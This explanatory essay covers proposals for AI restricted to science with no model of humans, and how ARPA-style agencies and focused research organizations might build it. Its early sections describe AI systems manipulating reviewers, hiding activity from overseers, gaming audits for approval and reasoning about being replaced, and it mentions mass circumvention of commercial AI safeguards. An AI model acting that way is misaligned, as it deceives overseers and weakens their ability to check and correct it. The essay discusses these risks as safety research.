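# ARPA-style agencies and focused research organizations as builders of restricted scientific AI

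## What are restricted scientific AI and the institutions that might build it?

Restricted scientific AI is artificial intelligence that works only on problems in mathematics, natural science and engineering, and contains no model of human minds or of itself. Some AI safety researchers propose it as an alternative to general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which learn from large amounts of human writing. A restricted system might predict the shape of a protein, prove a theorem or design a turbine blade. It would have no information about people's beliefs, desires or common mistakes, and its advocates expect this to make deception and manipulation much harder.

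The leading AI companies build general-purpose models, so someone else would probably have to build restricted ones. Two plausible candidates are ARPA-style agencies and focused research organizations (FROs). ARPA-style agencies are public funders modelled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where technical experts on fixed terms design and steer time-limited research programmes. They include ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health in the United States, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in the United Kingdom. FROs are time-limited nonprofits with full-time teams, each set up to remove one technical bottleneck and release the result as a public good.

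### Origins of the proposal

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in 2020 and called it "STEM AI". A developer would train a model purely on abstract scientific, engineering or mathematical problems, and use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a neural network represents internally, to check that the model was not reasoning about anything else. The check matters because a model can infer things that are not in its training data.

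Hubinger pointed to Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the fuller case against modelling people. Kumar and Garrabrant call any learned representation of human preferences, thinking or behaviour a "human model", and they recommend that safety researchers put more effort into approaches that work without human models. The *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had already circulated this recommendation. Much safety research relies on human models because human values are hard to write down as rules. Researchers instead have people approve or reject a system's outputs and train the system on those verdicts.

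A related design, the "behaviorist genie", bars an AI from modelling any mind in more detail than an approved list allows. This restriction covers its programmers, other AIs and some kinds of reflection on itself. The design limits self-modelling for much the same reason that it limits modelling people. A system with no representation of itself is less able to reason about how its overseers might test, alter or replace it.

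### The case for leaving people out

The most direct argument is that a good psychological model makes manipulation easier. It shows which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook, which helps a system break into secure systems, conceal activity from overseers and talk people into things. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with accurate models of people is only a small design change away from one that uses those models against them.

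Their other main argument is about audits, and it applies even to a system with no hostile aims. Suppose engineers ask an advanced AI to design a city's transit network. They run it on data from invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive metrics. Whether the engineers should trust it on the real city depends on what the system learned. If it learned only about transport, a design that looks good to a human reviewer is decent evidence of a good design. If it also learned what reviewers approve of, its training may have pushed it towards designs that win approval, whether or not they are good.

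Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidate designs are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones pass review. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system learns enough about reviewers to get 60% of its bad designs through, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, even though the reviewer has done nothing differently. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of the course material, so that a high mark becomes a less reliable sign of what the student knows. They concede that leaving people out of what the system learns does not entirely remove the problem, because developers who reject a flawed design and rebuild the system are themselves selecting, over many rounds, for outputs that get past them. This pressure is weaker, though, because it acts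 only when someone runs an audit and not at every step of training.

Another reason is that an ordinary programming error could flip the sign of a system's objective, so that it pursues the reverse of what its designers meant. A system built around abstract puzzles would then fail at puzzles, whereas one built around human preferences would have a detailed account of what people most want to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two worries that are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and predicting people, who pursue goals, might produce components inside the system that also pursue goals. They think the second adds only a little risk.

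Restriction may also make a system easier to inspect. If a model should contain nothing about people, its overseers can treat any sign of reasoning about people as an alarm. When a model legitimately reasons about people, overseers have to make a much finer distinction between reasoning meant to help someone and reasoning meant to manipulate them.

These claims rest on argument rather than experiment, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case as decisive. The audit argument is also stronger in some fields than in others. A computer can check a formal proof, and a proof checker has no psychology to exploit, so even a theorem prover trained on a great deal of human writing gains little from knowing how people think. A proposed reactor design has to convince human reviewers long before anyone can test it in full, so a system's ignorance of how reviewers think matters much more.

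### What the restriction costs

Hubinger named limited usefulness as one of the proposal's biggest obstacles. Much of the economic value of advanced AI lies in dealing with people, and a purely scientific system cannot sell, negotiate, teach or manage staff. But Hubinger argued that solving some purely technical problems, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major diseases. People who want advanced AI mainly for such gains might find the restriction acceptable.

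The restriction also limits how much these systems can contribute to AI safety. Researchers hope to use early advanced systems to help make later ones safe, but a system that cannot reason about people cannot help align other systems with human wishes. Hubinger warned that STEM AI might therefore speed up technological progress, including progress toward more powerful AI, without making that AI any safer.

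It is also unclear how far a developer can keep information about people out. The transit problem involves people because a transit network carries passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever composed them. *AI and World Models* (2026) faces a similar difficulty with its proposed "Engineer AI", which would only design engineering devices, such as computer programs, and would supply each with a theory of how it works and proofs that conventional software could check. To settle what a device is for, however, Engineer AI would have to converse with its user, which requires what the proposal calls common ground, a shared understanding of the situation. The strict version of the restriction therefore looks more attainable for tools with a formal input, such as a protein predictor that takes in a sequence of amino acids, than for tools that take requests in ordinary language.

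Human oversight creates a similar tension. Grading a physics system only on its answers tells it little about how people think, but also grading its reasoning, a common way to catch bad habits early, tells it far more. A developer who wants to keep information about people out of the system may have to give up some of this supervision.

The protection also might not last as systems grew more capable. Hubinger noted that a model that considers only scientific problems might still build another model that considers more. A very capable system with its own goals could also have reason to study the outside world, including people, to get resources. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for systems somewhat better than humans at science, and weaker for systems that are far better.

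### Restriction by training and restriction by use

A system is restricted by training if it never learned about people because its data and tasks excluded them. For example, a model trained only on protein structures maps amino acid sequences to the positions of atoms, a task that does not require a theory of what a biologist wants.

A system is restricted by use if it is a general model that has learned about people but is used only for scientific tasks. A chemistry department might license a general language model, instruct it to discuss only reactions and synthesis routes, and block every other request. The model might be excellent at chemistry, perhaps better than any specialised model. But it would retain whatever it had learned from novels, arguments and advice columns, and most of the safety case above would not apply to it.

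The two also differ in how easily they fail. Restriction by use depends on instructions, filters and access rules, and people get around these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that drew on more than 100 participants from 13 countries, cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Developers can instead try to suppress a capability after training, known as machine unlearning, but the agenda describes making the suppression robust as a persistent challenge. Filtering the data before training has worked better in at least one case. When researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, the model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as models treated only after training.

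That result does not show that filtering would work for information about people. Text about biological hazards is a small part of what people write, while information about people runs through nearly all of it. A developer who filtered all human psychology out of a language model's training text would have little text left. In practice, developers who want to restrict a model through its training would probably need other kinds of data, such as laboratory measurements, simulations and formal proofs. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a model for structural analysis that learns from validated physics simulations, and treats its inability to answer anything else as a deliberate and desirable limitation. The aim is reliability, because a model that cannot handle unfamiliar questions is less likely to answer them confidently and wrongly.

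A scientific AI can be restricted without being narrow. The Singapore agenda sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and describes those that combine all three as the hardest to control. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, is easy to control because it scores high on intelligence within its domain but lacks autonomy and generality. Hubinger's STEM AI would cover all of science and could score high on all three, while still containing no model of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines generality differently, and counts models that predict the structure of many classes of molecule as general-purpose because users can adapt them to a variety of tasks. AlphaFold's good behaviour is therefore fair evidence about small scientific tools, but much weaker evidence about a broad scientific reasoner, and limiting such a reasoner to physics would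 not be enough to show that it was safe.

### Four ways to organise the work

Four main types of institution could direct public and philanthropic money to restricted scientific AI. The figures for focused research organizations (FROs) come from *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), by Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who founded Convergent Research, the nonprofit that launches most FROs.

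| Form | Who picks the problem | Who directs the work | How long the money lasts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator grant | A researcher proposes it, and a funder selects among proposals, usually after peer review | The researcher | Usually three to five years | The researcher publishes and applies for another grant |
| National laboratory | Government sponsors and the laboratory's leadership | Permanent laboratory staff | Indefinitely, subject to government budgets | Projects close, but the staff and facilities remain |
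| ARPA-style agency | A programme manager, within the agency's mission | The programme manager steers outside teams towards milestones, which are technical results due by a set date | Usually three to five years per programme | The programme closes, and companies or other agencies may take up the results |
| FRO | Its founders and funders, around a single bottleneck | A full-time team of 10 to 30 people | Three to seven years, on a budget of $20–50 million | The tools pass to a lasting nonprofit, a public body or a company |

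The choice among these forms might matter because a scientific tool needs a lot of work that brings little reward. Someone has to collect and clean the data, write dependable software, and maintain both once other people rely on them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Emerging Technology*, argues that academic careers reward individual credit and so discourage systematic teamwork, while commercial incentives encourage teamwork but discourage public goods. UIDP (2025), a network of universities and companies, similarly observes that conventional research funding favours publications and gives little support to building open tools. Convergent Research's *About us* page describes the resulting gap as problems that are not exploratory enough for a university laboratory and not profitable enough in the near term for a start-up.

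DNA sequencing shows how valuable such tools can be. Marblestone and Gamick recount that the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from over $5,000 to less than a cent over two decades, through a lucky mix of a government megaproject, academic discovery and industrial innovation. Cheap sequencing then opened up precision medicine, species surveys from water samples and other uses its developers had not foreseen. No single laboratory or company could have captured more than a fraction of that value, so none had a reason to pay for all the work.

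The diagnosis warrants some caution because Convergent Research exists to create FROs and the Federation of American Scientists was urging the US government to fund them, so both have an interest in finding such a gap. Still, it fits restriction by training rather well. A developer of general-purpose models can gather text that people have already written, but a developer who wants to exclude people from the training data has to produce or assemble scientific data for the purpose, and the resulting product cannot serve the large market for systems that deal with people. Restriction by use requires much less of an institution. A funder can rent a general model that a company has already paid to build, and the funder's main task becomes policing what people do with it.

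## How does an ARPA-style agency run a programme?

An ARPA-style agency gives its programme managers powers that most public research funders leave to reviewers and to the researchers themselves. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify four elements that DARPA and ARPA-E have in common:

- The agency is free of many ordinary government rules.
- Its programme managers design programmes from the bottom up.
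- They have discretion over which projects to fund.
- They go on managing the projects after the money has gone out.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that these elements work best together, because a manager who is free to back a risky project also needs the power to redirect it or shut it down. The hypothesis is plausible, but they note that nobody had yet tested it on research programmes.

The example here is ARPA-E's GRIDS programme, which began in 2010 and looked for cheap ways to store electricity for the power grid. Much of the detail about how ARPA-E works comes from the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), whose committee of outside experts obtained the agency's internal project data. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on that committee and their two co-authors were its consultants, so their paper and the assessment are not independent sources.

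### Hiring a manager and finding a gap

Programme managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and usually serve a single term of three to five years. Both DARPA and ARPA-E can hire them outside the normal civil service rules, which allows faster offers and higher salaries. ARPA-E, which calls them programme directors, recruits mostly by word of mouth. Former directors told the National Academies that they came partly because they could support roughly 20 projects at once, compared with perhaps two or three at even the largest venture capital firm. They also found the short term motivating, because they had to find and back good ideas quickly.

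A new manager starts by looking for what ARPA-E calls "white space", meaning ideas that few people have explored or other funders have left out. The manager talks to researchers and companies, holds workshops, and then pitches a programme to colleagues and the agency's leaders, who try to find its weaknesses. Several former directors said the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. ARPA-H tests proposals with the Heilmeier Questions, named after a DARPA director of the 1970s, which include what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today and how anyone will know whether it has worked. Agency leaders influence the choice of topic mainly through whom they hire. For example, ARPA-E might recruit a geologist in the hope of getting a geothermal energy programme.

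At ARPA-E this stage can take up to 18 months of a director's 36-month contract, so a director typically creates only one programme. Projects then run for two or three years, and many continue after the director who chose them leaves. The National Academies found that 70% of the projects they examined changed director at least once, but found no evidence that these changes did harm. Still, the person who sets a target is often not the person who decides whether a team has met it. A director who wanted a scientific AI system to stay free of data about people would therefore have to write that requirement into the project agreements, because a successor might not share the concern.

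### Setting a numerical target

The US grid could store little electricity in 2010. Most storage was pumped hydropower, which moves water uphill when electricity is plentiful and releases it through turbines later. Only some places have suitable terrain for it. Batteries can go almost anywhere, but they were expensive. ARPA-E's booklet *The First Seven Years* (2016) gives estimates from that time of $400–950 per kilowatt-hour of capacity for advanced lead-acid systems, $910–1,250 for vanadium flow batteries and $950–1,900 for lithium-ion. The agency judged that costs had to fall about tenfold to transform the grid, and set a target of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

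The number came from a calculation of how much storage adds to the cost of electricity each time someone uses it:

cost per kilowatt-hour delivered = capital cost per kilowatt-hour of capacity ÷ (number of cycles × round-trip efficiency)

A cycle is one full charge and discharge, and round-trip efficiency is the share of stored energy that comes back out. A battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, lasts 5,000 cycles and returns 80% of its energy adds $100 ÷ (5,000 × 0.8), or 2.5 cents, to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it delivers. ARPA-E judged this cheap enough for wide use of renewable power. A lead-acid system at $400 per kilowatt-hour that lasted about 1,000 cycles, typical of older installations, would add 50 cents at the same efficiency.

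Price alone would also have been a poor target because, by the same calculation, a battery that cost $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity but wore out after 500 cycles would still add 25 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour of electricity. The GRIDS targets therefore also included 5,000 cycles with less than 20% loss of performance, efficiency above 80%, and the ability to reach full power within ten minutes and sustain it for more than an hour. Applicants had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour to qualify for funding, and the agency could later judge each project against the same figure. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the storage industry also came to use it as the benchmark for its own costs.

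The market has since roughly reached that benchmark. Complete systems that can discharge for four hours cost an average of $110 per kilowatt-hour worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF in Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. Average system prices ranged from $73 in China to $219 in the United States. Battery racks for stationary storage cost $89 in 2026, even after a 23% rise that year, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The rack price excludes power conversion, site preparation and installation, so it is not directly comparable with the system prices.

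They are also weak evidence that GRIDS succeeded. The racks in that survey hold lithium-ion batteries, while GRIDS backed alternatives such as zinc-air, zinc-manganese and flow batteries. ARPA-E had identified a price that mattered, but much of the industry reached it with a different technology. It is much harder to tell how far a programme helped to meet a numerical target than to check whether the target has been met.

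### Choosing the teams

ARPA-E usually asks for short concept papers, encourages some applicants to submit full applications, and has outside reviewers score them. By the end of 2015 it had received 10,227 concept papers and 2,335 full applications. It selected 24% of the full applications, and about 5% of applicants made it through the whole process.

Directors read the reviews but do not have to follow the scores. Selected proposals averaged 3.7 out of 5 and rejected ones 3.3, and almost half of the funded projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen proposals in order of score until the money ran out. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick those the reviewers disagreed about.

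The main argument for this discretion is that reviewers tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas. The National Academies cite a randomised study in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. But they also cite research on medical grants in which projects with worse scores later produced fewer papers, citations and patents, so the scores do help predict results. ARPA-E's practice of consulting reviewers without being bound by their advice is a reasonable response to both findings.

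DARPA's managers have even more freedom. They can choose teams without outside peer review, and they also put teams together themselves. For ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, the programme manager Robert Taylor passed over the defence contractor Raytheon for an assembled team that included the smaller firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he considered a better "cultural fit".

According to ARPA-E's *GRIDS Grid-Scale Renewable Energy Storage Program* (2012), GRIDS divided $27.7 million among 12 projects, an average of about $2.3 million each. The projects covered several kinds of battery and flywheels, which store energy in a spinning mass. Managers often fund competing approaches because they cannot know in advance which will work.

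One weakness of discretion is that results depend heavily on the talent of a few people. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that managers are hard to hold to account. They leave after a few years, and a programme's failure need not affect their next job. The main check is their reputation among researchers in the field, many of whom may want funding from the same agency.

### Reviewing, changing and stopping projects

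Before work begins, each team negotiates a budget and milestones with the manager. At ARPA-E, the team reports every quarter, and the director rates the project green, yellow or red. A green project is on track, a yellow one has missed milestones but can recover, and a red one has missed major go/no-go milestones and may not recover. Over the period the National Academies studied, directors rated 55% of project-quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

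When a team misses a milestone, the director usually talks to the team first to find out what it has learned, and may then lower the technical target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share with any change to their milestones is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes to a milestone's content.

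An ARPA-E project can move far from its original plan, in ways that an ordinary contract might count as failure. In 2010, the agency awarded Infinia Technology about $3 million to build an efficient air conditioner without refrigerants that warm the climate. Early testing and market research suggested that the technology suited freezers better, so ARPA-E and the company added a commercial freezer to the project and set a new efficiency target of 1.4 units of cooling per unit of energy. A prototype reached 1.0 in late 2015, and the team had identified ways to close the gap. The project ended in March 2016, five and a half years after it began.

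Active management at ARPA-E mostly meant adjusting and extending projects. The agency ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, and on average it added $0.2 million and half a year to a project. ARPA-H may well be stricter. In its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), the agency's director, Alicia Jackson, writes that ARPA-H quickly ends projects that miss their milestones and moves the money to better ones.

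When a project ends, someone else has to develop the technology further. The National Academies thought it unreasonable to expect an energy technology to go from concept to market within a three-year project. ARPA-E assigns each team a "technology-to-market" adviser. Its acting director, Jennifer Gerbi, said in a January 2026 interview that the agency helps teams identify a first market (Bennet, 2026, *ARPA-E Acting Director Jennifer Gerbi Discusses High-Risk, High-Reward Investments*). Small university spin-offs told the National Academies that this advice worked well, while companies with commercial experience got little from it. Since 2019, ARPA-E has also offered more money to scale up some technologies it funded earlier.

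### When an early review saves money

The case for reviews is that they free money from failing projects. In a hypothetical example, an agency funds ten projects at $1 million a year each for three years, and two succeed. It spends $30 million, or $15 million per success.

Now suppose that a review after the first year passes 90% of the projects that would succeed and 40% of those that would fail. On average, 1.8 of the two future successes and 3.2 of the eight future failures continue. The agency spends $10 million on the first year of all ten projects and another $10 million on the last two years of the five that continue, so each success now costs about $11 million. If the review instead passed half of each group at random, the agency would spend the same $20 million and get one success on average.

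| | Projects that continue | Total spending | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | $30 million | 2 | $15 million |
| Review that predicts success fairly well | 5 | $20 million | 1.8 | About $11 million |
| Review that picks at random | 5 | $20 million | 1 | $20 million |

Milestones therefore help only when early results predict later ones. A random review is worse than no review, because the agency has already paid for the first year of the good projects it stops. With a predictive review, the agency could put the $10 million it saves into new projects. The original $30 million would then start 15 projects and yield 2.7 successes instead of two.

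When successes are rare, wrongly stopping one costs far more than letting a weak project run on. In this example, a review that keeps 90% of future successes lowers the cost per success if it stops more than about 16% of future failures. A harsher review that keeps only half of the successes has to stop more than 81% of the failures to do the same. ARPA-E's reluctance to end projects may therefore be sensible, but it also means that termination cannot have saved the agency much. If the agency ended 6% of the projects in the example after a year, and all of them were future failures, the cost per success would fall only to about $14.4 million.

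ARPA-E's project ratings give some idea of how well early results predict later ones. A green project had a 78% chance of being green again the next quarter, and a red project had a 66% chance of staying red. If each rating depended only on the one before it, a project that was green today would have about a 53% chance of being green a year later, compared with about 28% for one that was red. The ratings seem to have some predictive value, but many struggling projects recover. These figures may still overstate that value, since a director can turn a project green by relaxing a milestone, without any improvement in the technology.

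DARPA has swung between loose and strict milestones for decades. In the 1960s its managers had wide autonomy, issued broad calls for ideas and funded people they trusted. The Vietnam War brought pressure for military results, and George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews. DARPA went back to broad calls and more freedom for researchers in the 1990s. Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, then made more use of go/no-go deadlines and ended projects that missed them. Teams reported every quarter throughout, so the main change was in how DARPA treated those that fell behind.

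Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half, although the total budget stayed level. Strict deadlines may have contributed, but Tether was also moving the agency towards applied military work, which would have favoured companies anyway. Strict reviews suit engineering problems in which each step builds on the last, but they suit exploratory work less well because a good idea and a bad one may look much the same after a year.

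A programme to build restricted scientific AI would probably include some teams that already have good data and others that must first build an instrument to collect it. A team with data can test a model on held-out examples within months, and a poor result is informative. A team building an instrument may have no useful model for two years, so a manager who judged both by model accuracy would stop it too early. It would be better to judge that team by how many reliable measurements it had produced and what each one cost.

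### Which problems suit the model

Azoulay and colleagues propose a test for whether a problem is "ARPA-ble", and it has three conditions.

An ARPA-style agency must be able to break its mission into measurable goals and track progress towards them. The BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, would probably not suit such an agency, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. Basic research with no use in view, such as high-energy physics, is also a poor fit for a similar reason.

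The ARPA model suits young technologies with room to improve. Technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, on which early effort brings little progress, further effort brings a lot, and returns then diminish. The model fits the start of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have worked on it. A programme to slightly improve a mature technology does not need such risk-taking.

One test for using an ARPA-style agency is whether the existing innovation system fails to carry ideas forward. If companies would develop the technology anyway, the agency has little reason to step in. New energy technologies often need a lot of capital for demonstration and have to compete with established suppliers from the start. The system works better for drugs, because start-ups can take a drug through early trials and sell it to a larger company. This somewhat weakens the case for ARPA-H, which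 was founded after the test was published. ARPA-H in effect replies that many health problems are still too risky for traditional funders and too early for industry, which may be true of technologies that do not fit the usual route for a new drug.

Restricted scientific AI can meet the first condition if the manager chooses the goal well. "Understand the brain" fails whether scientists or software do the work. Two invented targets that would pass are "halve the error in predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, for molecules unlike any in the training data" and "cut the cost of a reliable binding measurement from $100 to $1". The cost target closely resembles the one in GRIDS, and it may be the more useful because cheaper measurements would help every developer who restricts a system by training.

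Whether the second condition is met depends on the field. Protein structure prediction has already made its major advance, while fields without large, consistent datasets are still at an early stage. The third condition looks easier to meet, since companies have little commercial reason to build restricted systems or their datasets.

However, the test does not check the restriction itself, because a model can predict accurately and still have learned about people. A team that must reach a target score by its next review also has a strong reason to start from a general-purpose model trained on human writing, if that model scores better. An agency that cared about the restriction would have to make it a condition of entry, much as GRIDS did with its cost projection. It could, for example, publish a list of permitted data sources and audit each team's training data against it. That would be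 much easier than inspecting a finished model for traces of human psychology, although a capable model might still infer things that were absent from its data.

### How the four agencies differ

DARPA, ARPA-E, ARPA-H and ARIA share the basic design, but they serve different missions and have very different resources.

| Agency | Mission | Who takes up the results | Budget | Legal freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
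| DARPA | Create technological surprise for US national security | The armed forces, and often civilian industry | $3.44 billion requested for fiscal 2019; $1.73 billion requested for one budget line in fiscal 2026 | Flexible hiring and contracting |
| ARPA-E | Advance energy technologies that industry is unlikely to fund alone | Energy companies and investors | $350 million in fiscal 2026 | Flexible hiring and contracting; the director reports to the energy secretary |
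| ARPA-H | Speed up better health outcomes for Americans | Health companies, investors and other funders | $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026 | Flexible hiring and contracting, and cash prizes |
| ARIA | Fund high-risk research across science and technology | No designated customer | £800 million initially, spread over several years | Exempt from freedom of information law and ordinary procurement rules |

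DARPA is the oldest and largest ARPA-style agency. The $3.44 billion figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), and the 2026 figure, from HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, covers only the part of its work closest to military use. DARPA has an obvious customer in the armed forces. Having that customer matters less than it once did, because the military now buys only a small fraction of the world's computers and microprocessors, and DARPA has to influence civilian industry to get the technology it wants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that DARPA benefits more from its clear mission than from having a military customer.

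All three US agencies can use other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from many ordinary grant and procurement rules. These let an agency negotiate terms such as intellectual property rights, and they attract companies that would not otherwise work with the government. An agency funding restricted AI could also use them to write limits on training data or later use into the contract.

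ARPA-E and ARPA-H depend more on political favour. ARPA-E's budget fell from $460 million in fiscal 2025 to $350 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $200 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That would pay for one open call and at most two new focused programmes. The administration has also proposed cutting ARPA-H's budget from $1.5 billion to $945 million, although it asked for the same $945 million a year earlier and Congress provided the full $1.5 billion. Priorities also change. GRIDS aimed to connect renewable power to the grid, whereas ARPA-E's current budget request emphasises "firm, baseload power" from plants that can run around the clock. A programme that needs five years of steady support could easily span two such changes.

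ARIA has more protection because the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows it to give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure and bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years. It can work in any scientific field and already funds AI research through its Safeguarded AI programme. But it has no ready customer for its results, and its exemption from freedom of information requests makes it harder for outsiders to check what it funds.

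The choice of agency would also affect how easily a tool could be kept restricted. An ARPA-E programme on battery materials would need little data about people. ARPA-H could likewise fund a model of proteins or tissue with little such data, but much of its work concerns patients, and a model trained on doctors' notes would learn a good deal about what people believe, fear and want.

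## How does a focused research organization work?

An FRO gives a whole technical problem to one full-time team, whereas an ARPA-style agency would divide it among many outside teams. The two can cost about the same, since the whole GRIDS programme cost no more than a typical FRO. A mid-range FRO would have 20 people and $35 million for five years. That is $350,000 per person per year, which has to cover salaries, equipment, materials and computing.

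### Work that falls between institutions

E11 Bio, one of the first FROs, is the kind of project that advocates of the model have in mind. It aims to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. It labels individual cells with coloured proteins, swells the tissue to several times its natural size, images it under a microscope, and uses machine learning to trace each cell through the images.

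A university group could work on the labels, the microscopy or the software, but it rarely employs enough engineers to build all three. Several groups could share the work in a consortium, but a change to the labels may force changes to the microscopy and the software, and nobody in a consortium can tell independent laboratories to stop their current work and adapt. A start-up could tell its teams to do so, but its investors would expect to profit from the method, and E11 Bio plans to make its method available to all researchers.

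Marblestone and Gamick do not think most research needs an FRO. They estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities suited to an FRO. At $20–50 million each, filling all these gaps would cost $2–10 billion. The estimate is early and comes from people who launch FROs for a living, so it deserves some scepticism. But it suggests that even the format's strongest supporters see FROs as a supplement to grants and companies.

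### Convergent Research

The idea came from Ed Boyden's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where several researchers had tried to start large brain-mapping projects and found little support. Sam Rodriques, then a doctoral student, ended a 2019 thesis by calling for a new structure, similar to a company but nonprofit and dedicated to science. According to MIT (2025), Adam Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same gap. Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil, a former US government technology official, used the first donations to launch Convergent Research in 2021. E11 Bio and Cultivarium, which develops tools for growing and engineering microbes, followed the same year.

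Convergent Research has since raised almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions. By April 2026 it had launched ten FROs in the United States, in fields including immunology, ocean chemistry and mathematics. That is roughly $40 million per FRO, although some of the money presumably pays for Convergent's own work.

The FROs are Convergent's subsidiaries. Convergent sits on their boards, deals with funders on their behalf, and provides some shared services such as human resources. It calls this role "mission control". It can press a team to meet its most important milestones or help replace the team's executives.

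### Choosing a problem and a team

Convergent looks for missing tools that are holding back many different projects. Marblestone and Gamick compare science to the "tech tree" in strategy games, in which a basic invention makes several later ones possible, and they favour filling the more basic gaps. Convergent launched an FRO for proof-checking software because so much science depends on mathematics, though the field had seemed an unlikely candidate since much of it needs only pen and paper.

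Good ideas for FROs are hard to collect. Drafting a detailed plan for a 20-person organisation takes scientists away from experiments and papers, and they have little reason to do it unless a funder is visibly interested. Convergent therefore questions scientists and funders at the same time, runs workshops and commissions surveys of particular fields. It then discards any project that a university, company or government laboratory could do.

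Its work with ARIA in the United Kingdom shows how selective the process can be. The two organisations invited proposals in several areas of interest to ARIA, including mathematics for safe AI, and received nearly 100 applications. Five founding teams joined a six-month residency to develop their plans. ARIA then funded two new FROs, which Convergent Research's *Meridial and Echo Labs aim to build new scientific infrastructure* (2026) announced in April:

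- Meridial received an initial £14 million to build a microscopy platform that tracks connections between brain cells in living animals over time.
- Echo Labs received an initial £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems.

One of the residency's concepts was for hardware that could help govern AI, but both FROs that ARIA announced build scientific measurement tools. Those tools could one day supply training data for restricted scientific AI, though neither FRO exists for that purpose.

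The £7 million for Echo Labs is well below an FRO's usual budget, so it may be a first instalment. Convergent has said it wants to start some projects with just enough money to tackle their first problems and find out whether a full-sized FRO makes sense. Like an early go/no-go review, this saves money only if progress on the first problems is a reasonable guide to progress on the later ones.

Founders tend to be scientists, and graduate school rarely teaches anyone to run a large project. Marblestone and Gamick report that some founders struggle to make big decisions quickly, to release results before they feel perfect, or to manage a growing staff. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and advises founders to hire operational and technical leaders with industry experience early on.

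### One team or many

An ARPA programme has the advantage when any one of several approaches would solve the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 teams each try a different battery chemistry and each has an independent 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86%, which would be hard for a single team trying one chemistry to match.

An FRO has an advantage over separate teams when many parts have to work together. Suppose a tool needs an instrument, a chemical process, a dataset, a model and user software. If five separate teams each have an 80% chance of delivering a part that fits the others, the chance that the whole tool works is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A single team might notice mismatches sooner and move people to whichever part is stuck. If that raised each part's chance to 95%, the tool's chance would rise to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.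 The 95% is a guess, but even a modest gain on each part compounds across all five.

Restricted scientific AI could suit either a focused research organization (FRO) or an ARPA programme. An FRO suits work that has to be done in sequence. For example, a developer who wants to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins, and who has to create the training data, needs a cheap measurement method, then a large and consistent dataset, and only then a model. If a good dataset already exists but it is unclear which model design works best, an ARPA programme could fund several designs and compare them.

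An ARPA programme manager can drop a failing team and keep the programme going, but an FRO has only one team. The people best placed to see that an FRO is failing usually work there and would lose their jobs if it closed. Convergent's seats on FRO boards provide some outside judgement, although Convergent also has a reputation to protect.

In return, an FRO offers continuity. Its founders can stay from beginning to end and keep to any rule about training data that they set at the start, whereas most ARPA-E projects change director partway through.

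### Milestones that can move

Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing quantitative intermediate and final targets into contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could not forecast the right targets years ahead, and learned most from failures they had not planned for. An FRO now has one fixed long-term aim and a set of specific intermediate goals that can change. The team also sets near-term tasks, such as hiring a laboratory manager or rerunning a set of samples, and replans them several times a year.

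Convergent has kept go/no-go points, which test whether a project's premise still holds and can justify abandoning it early. ARPA-E often adjusts its milestones too, so the contrast with ARPA practice is smaller than it first appears.

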